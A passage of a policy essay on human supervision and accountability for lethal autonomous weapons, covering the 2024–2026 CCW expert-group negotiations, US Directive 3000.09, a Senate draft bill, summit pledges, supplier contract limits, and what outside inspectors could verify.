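A log that covers only the operator would make the crumple zone worse. Devitt notes that Palantir advertises a secure record of what operators and AI do on its platform, and worries that the company's marketing puts responsibility back on the users. If the log contains every click the officer makes but not the developer's test results or the commander's staffing decisions, investigators will find the officer's mistakes first. Someone outside the unit should hold a copy, because the people under investigation could otherwise edit it. An attack drone may also destroy its own log on impact, so the records made before launch have to be good enough for investigators to use without it.

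### How much blame is fair

A person's blame for an automated decision should not exceed the control, information and time they had. Having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. The medic, for example, had complete control over the list but false information. This limit goes further than the tracing condition for meaningful human control, which requires that some suitable person can answer for a system, because it also limits how much each person should answer for. A numerical score of someone's causal share cannot replace this limit because it leaves out what they should have known.

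People who prevent themselves from learning the relevant facts cannot use their ignorance as an excuse, as Devitt notes. That would cover a buyer who never opened the test report and, in part, the driver with the phone. Lack of time is not always an excuse either. The commander with 90 seconds may be unable to verify a target but can refuse to strike it, as The Cove notes. If waiting would endanger nobody, approving a strike without time to check it deserves blame. The medic, however, could not safely refuse the whole list.

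Whoever set the deadline, withheld the information or removed the second reviewer should answer for doing so. Sometimes a thorough inquiry will find that nobody deserves blame, but the state should still compensate the family and explain what went wrong. Anyone who then puts the same system back into service unchanged will know how it can fail, which the people before them did not.

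## What states have agreed about supervision and where they part

States agree that people must supervise autonomous weapons and be accountable for what the weapons do. They disagree about whether this requires new law and about what a supervisor must be able to do. Most of the negotiations have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines and ban blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

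From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days of formal meetings there drafting "elements of an instrument", without settling whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The chair had to stop the clock to meet that date, and Human Rights Watch reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

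### Paragraph 36

Paragraph 36 of the draft report deals with human judgment and control. An earlier version appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), named after the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems. According to that version, these weapons need "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to stay within the law, and states should:

- keep each weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and considers the ethics
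- make sure that the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning in the field
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it destroys or disables itself
- keep it inside a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects

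This is supervision by limits set in advance, as with the gun at the supply depot. A commander has to understand the weapon and choose its limits, but does not have to approve or even watch a strike. The fourth measure does not require a stop button either, because a munition that destroys itself after an hour would satisfy it.

Only the last measure came close to the view that a person must decide each use of force against people. Because people are not objects, a state that followed the measure literally could not use an autonomous weapon against soldiers. The July 2026 draft left the measure out. *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) repeated the ICRC's call to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit others to targeting objects that are military by nature. The ICRC fears that if weapons that target people exist, police forces, armed groups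 and criminals will use them too. Human Rights Watch also wanted a ban, but its statement in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) left that for later negotiations.

The experts weakened the draft further before they adopted it. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to ethics, to design and development, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The changes also narrowed the text from international law to the law of war. Nine months earlier, the UN General Assembly had affirmed in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) that human rights law also applies to these weapons.

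The deletion of predictability is probably the worst loss for a supervisor, since a perimeter is useful only if the commander can roughly foresee what the weapon will do inside it. The chair told a later meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the agreed measures still depend on people being able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects. That is hard with an unpredictable weapon. But without the deleted words, critics have less to cite when a state says its testing was good enough. At the same meeting, France listed other gaps, including how far a weapon may change its own mission parameters and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review.

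### Who or what does the controlling

Reaching Critical Will reported that before the final session, the chair asked governments whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages its targets. Even the ICRC thinks the law does not always require it. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC said that people must control the weapon's effects in each attack, which they can do without controlling the weapon directly.

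Governments then argued over whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment", and the final text uses the second. Israel had objected that the first version suggested continuous human control while the weapon operates. The new order makes it easier to argue that only the judgment has to be human, and that a timer, a perimeter or the software itself can supply the control. Britain also liked the change because it regards human control as only one part of a larger set of controls. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the paragraph also made clear that people exercise the control, directly or indirectly. Bangladesh worried that "indirectly" would let the human role become remote or procedural.

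Singapore opposed a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgment while the weapon is operating. It said this contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Air defence does leave too little time, but the munition in the valley circled for forty minutes, and a person with a working link could have called it off at any time. The experts could have required this ability wherever it is feasible.

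They also disagreed about whether the measures are compulsory. The ICRC called them a minimum and pointed out that they don't prescribe a particular area or number of hours. Canada did not regard them as existing obligations or as a list to follow in full. During the session, the chair circulated a revision that left out the limit on the number of engagements, which was the only limit that still worked at the supply depot when the commander's predictions were wrong. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked for it to be restored.

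According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the words "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. But Austria wanted the same text to become the basis of a treaty. The subtitle of the EJIL: Talk! commentary, "Consensus Without Agreement?", fits this result.

The experts did agree for the first time on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. The December version is close to the American definition. The chair stated on record that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that planners have chosen, such as a particular formation, and a category of targets from which the system chooses. Whether the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia fits the definition depends on this distinction.

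Decision-support systems like Maven and Lavender fall outside this definition because a person acts on their output. Software that ranks an army's wounded for treatment also falls outside it and is exempt from the EU AI Act.

### Two more years

The review conference that had to decide what to do with the report opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the proposed mandate shrank during the week. A clear majority initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on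 Saturday morning, the text still included a commitment to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by 3:30 the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

Jurist reports that the experts now have 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". This is better than more open-ended discussion because the group now has to work towards an instrument. But the United States and Russia can block a binding text in 2028, as they blocked a treaty mandate in 2026.

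The number of states counted as supporting the treaty depends on how support is defined. In a UN committee in November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution calling for urgent work on an instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. At the conference, the group recorded 98 that supported negotiating one or were open to it. Under the consensus rule, a single state can block the treaty regardless of how many support it.

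Løvold concludes that states that want rules will have to make them in another forum, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. South Africa, India and South Korea warned in September against splitting the work between forums, and a treaty without the main military powers would leave out the states most able to build these weapons. Still, the mine ban was worth having even without some of those powers.

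### The reasons each side gives

Governments that want a treaty argue that the existing law of war was not written with automated targeting in mind. The chair, quoted in a Reuters report on ThePrint, summarised their concern as an accountability gap, because the law places duties on states and individuals but not on machines. Austria adds that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Both arguments concern clarity as much as restraint, and a non-binding text could provide some of that clarity.

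The United States responds that the law already requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that people are already accountable for the results. It also argues that fixed standards would hold back its forces against enemies who ignore those standards. In March 2026, its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute. A commander could meet that standard without being able to stop the weapon.

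The Lieber analysis says that a rigid rule could keep operators in constant manual mode. That is a fair objection to requiring approval of every shot, but paragraph 36 does not require this and allows indirect control. The argument about enemies is harder to answer. A treaty would bind rivals only if they joined it and others could tell whether they were complying. In September, the American delegation asked for more sessions over several years and for voluntary exchanges about national practice.

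Russia also considers existing law sufficient and wants each state to choose its own forms of control. It told the September meeting that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could do less harm in war. The view that machines should act alone where that saves more lives rests mainly on that claim, but Russia gave no error rates in its statement to support it.

China says that these weapons must always remain under human control and that it supports a binding treaty once "conditions are ripe". The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) shows how little China would prohibit. A banned weapon would have to meet five criteria at once:

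1. It is lethal.
2. Nobody can intervene while it operates.
3. Nobody can terminate its operation.
4. Its effects are indiscriminate.
5. It evolves beyond human control.

The valley munition would fall outside this ban because it does not learn, even if nobody could recall it and it killed a surrendering soldier. The ban would also add almost nothing to existing law, which already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. For weapons outside the ban, China asks for "appropriate" human involvement, which is very close to the American standard.

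### Directive 3000.09 and the Senate's text

American forces already have a more detailed rule than anything the experts in Geneva have agreed. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", senior reviews, realistic tests, limits on time and area, and a legal review of each weapon. According to the Lieber Institute's May analysis, this means in practice that commanders and operators must be able to understand the system and to intervene or override it when necessary. The Pentagon has much discretion over what counts as necessary. It can also rewrite the directive without a vote because it is internal policy, and President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026.

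The rewrite matters more because the armed forces are preparing to use many more of these weapons. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027, according to the Pentagon memo that Vincent obtained. The milestones in Vincent's report do not include a new version of the directive.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would put much of the current policy into law. As Arms Control Today describes it, the draft would require:

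- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene in or end an operation
- fail-safes that let a person take manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

The draft takes the same basic approach as the directive but would better equip supervisors. If the courts and the Pentagon read the text literally, an operator would need a live role as well as limits set beforehand. That requirement would be hard to meet with drones that have to fly under jamming. The target records would also help investigators, but they would cover only the machine's actions, leaving out what the supervisor checked and what the buyer knew about the test results.

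The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. It also requires the Pentagon's testing office to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The committee chose a much stricter rule for nuclear weapons, under which a person, not an AI, would have to make each decision to launch or detonate one. But the draft does not prohibit AI from choosing nuclear targets, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that prohibition in a separate bill. An officer could therefore receive a machine's list of targets with only minutes to approve it, and the problems of automation bias would recur with far more serious consequences.

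A committee draft becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it. This draft would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. At least that part seems not to have become law by 30 November, because in its memo of that date the Pentagon still planned for the possibility that Congress would pass no such legislation.

### Promises made at summits

Governments have also made political promises that are not legally binding. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Reuters reported that 35 of them signed a declaration affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, and that the United States and China did not. Responsibility is easy to affirm because a commander can be responsible for a weapon without being able to influence what it does after launch.

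Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke.

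Even if the promise were written down, the word "involved" would require little. It covers both an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds and a planner who draws a perimeter a month in advance. The promise may still be a useful start, because each government can now quote it to the other, but without a text they cannot argue about what it means.

### May a supplier limit how an army uses its software?

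Companies that supply the software can try to set their own rules. In early 2026, Anthropic, whose model Claude forms part of Maven, wanted contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on access for "any lawful use". The Lieber Institute notes that OpenAI's resulting agreement with the Pentagon referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

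Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons permanently. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use the company's models for that purpose, but that no company should dictate its operational decisions.

Each side has a good point, but about a different question. A supplier often knows better than its customer how its product fails, and a developer who sells software for a purpose it cannot safely serve shares the blame when someone dies. The supplier therefore has good reason to refuse such a use until tests show that the software is fit for it. This doesn't give the supplier authority over which lawful operations a country conducts, because voters can remove a government but not a company's directors, and a commander under attack has no time to wait for a lawyer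 to interpret a contract.

A contractual limit is a fragile form of supervision because the customer can turn to a competitor. A limit that refers to existing policy may not last either. If the contract follows the policy as it changes, the Pentagon can loosen the limit on its own, and it already has orders to rewrite the directive.

### What an outsider could check

If nobody outside the armed forces can check whether they follow a rule, compliance depends on their honesty. According to the Lieber Institute's analysis of China, compliance rests mainly on each state's review of its own weapons, and China, like other major powers, reveals very little about these reviews.

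| Rule | What an outsider could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and number of strikes (paragraph 36) | The fuel, warheads and self-destruct timer of a captured weapon | The limits that the commander entered |
| Ban on autonomous attacks against people (proposed by the ICRC) | Whether a state openly buys or sells such weapons | Whether a person or the software chose a particular victim |
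| Appropriate levels of human judgment (Directive 3000.09) | That a review procedure exists | How officials applied it to a secret weapon |
| Target records and incident repository (Senate draft) | The records, if Congress or a court can demand them | Incidents that nobody reported |
| Humans always involved (Bessent's account) | Almost nothing | What the person knew and could change |
| Supplier's limits on use | The contract, if someone publishes it | How the armed forces use the software on secret networks |

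Physical limits are the easiest to check. A drone with one warhead and twenty minutes of fuel cannot make many mistakes or make them far away, whatever its software does. Software limits are much harder to check, because an army can change them after an inspector leaves, just as a Patriot crew can switch its battery to automatic fire. The experts' definition makes inspection a little easier, because an inspector would have to establish only what a weapon can do, not what its owner intended.

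Governments are unlikely to let one another inspect their software. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data, and the exchanges of practice that India and the United States favour would be voluntary. But observers could test supervisors without seeing any code. In a joint exercise run at the pace of a real campaign, they could plant errors and measure how often officers catch them and how often they raise false alarms. An army might perform better in front of visitors than in a war, so the results would show the best its supervisors can do. None of the rules in the table requires such a test.
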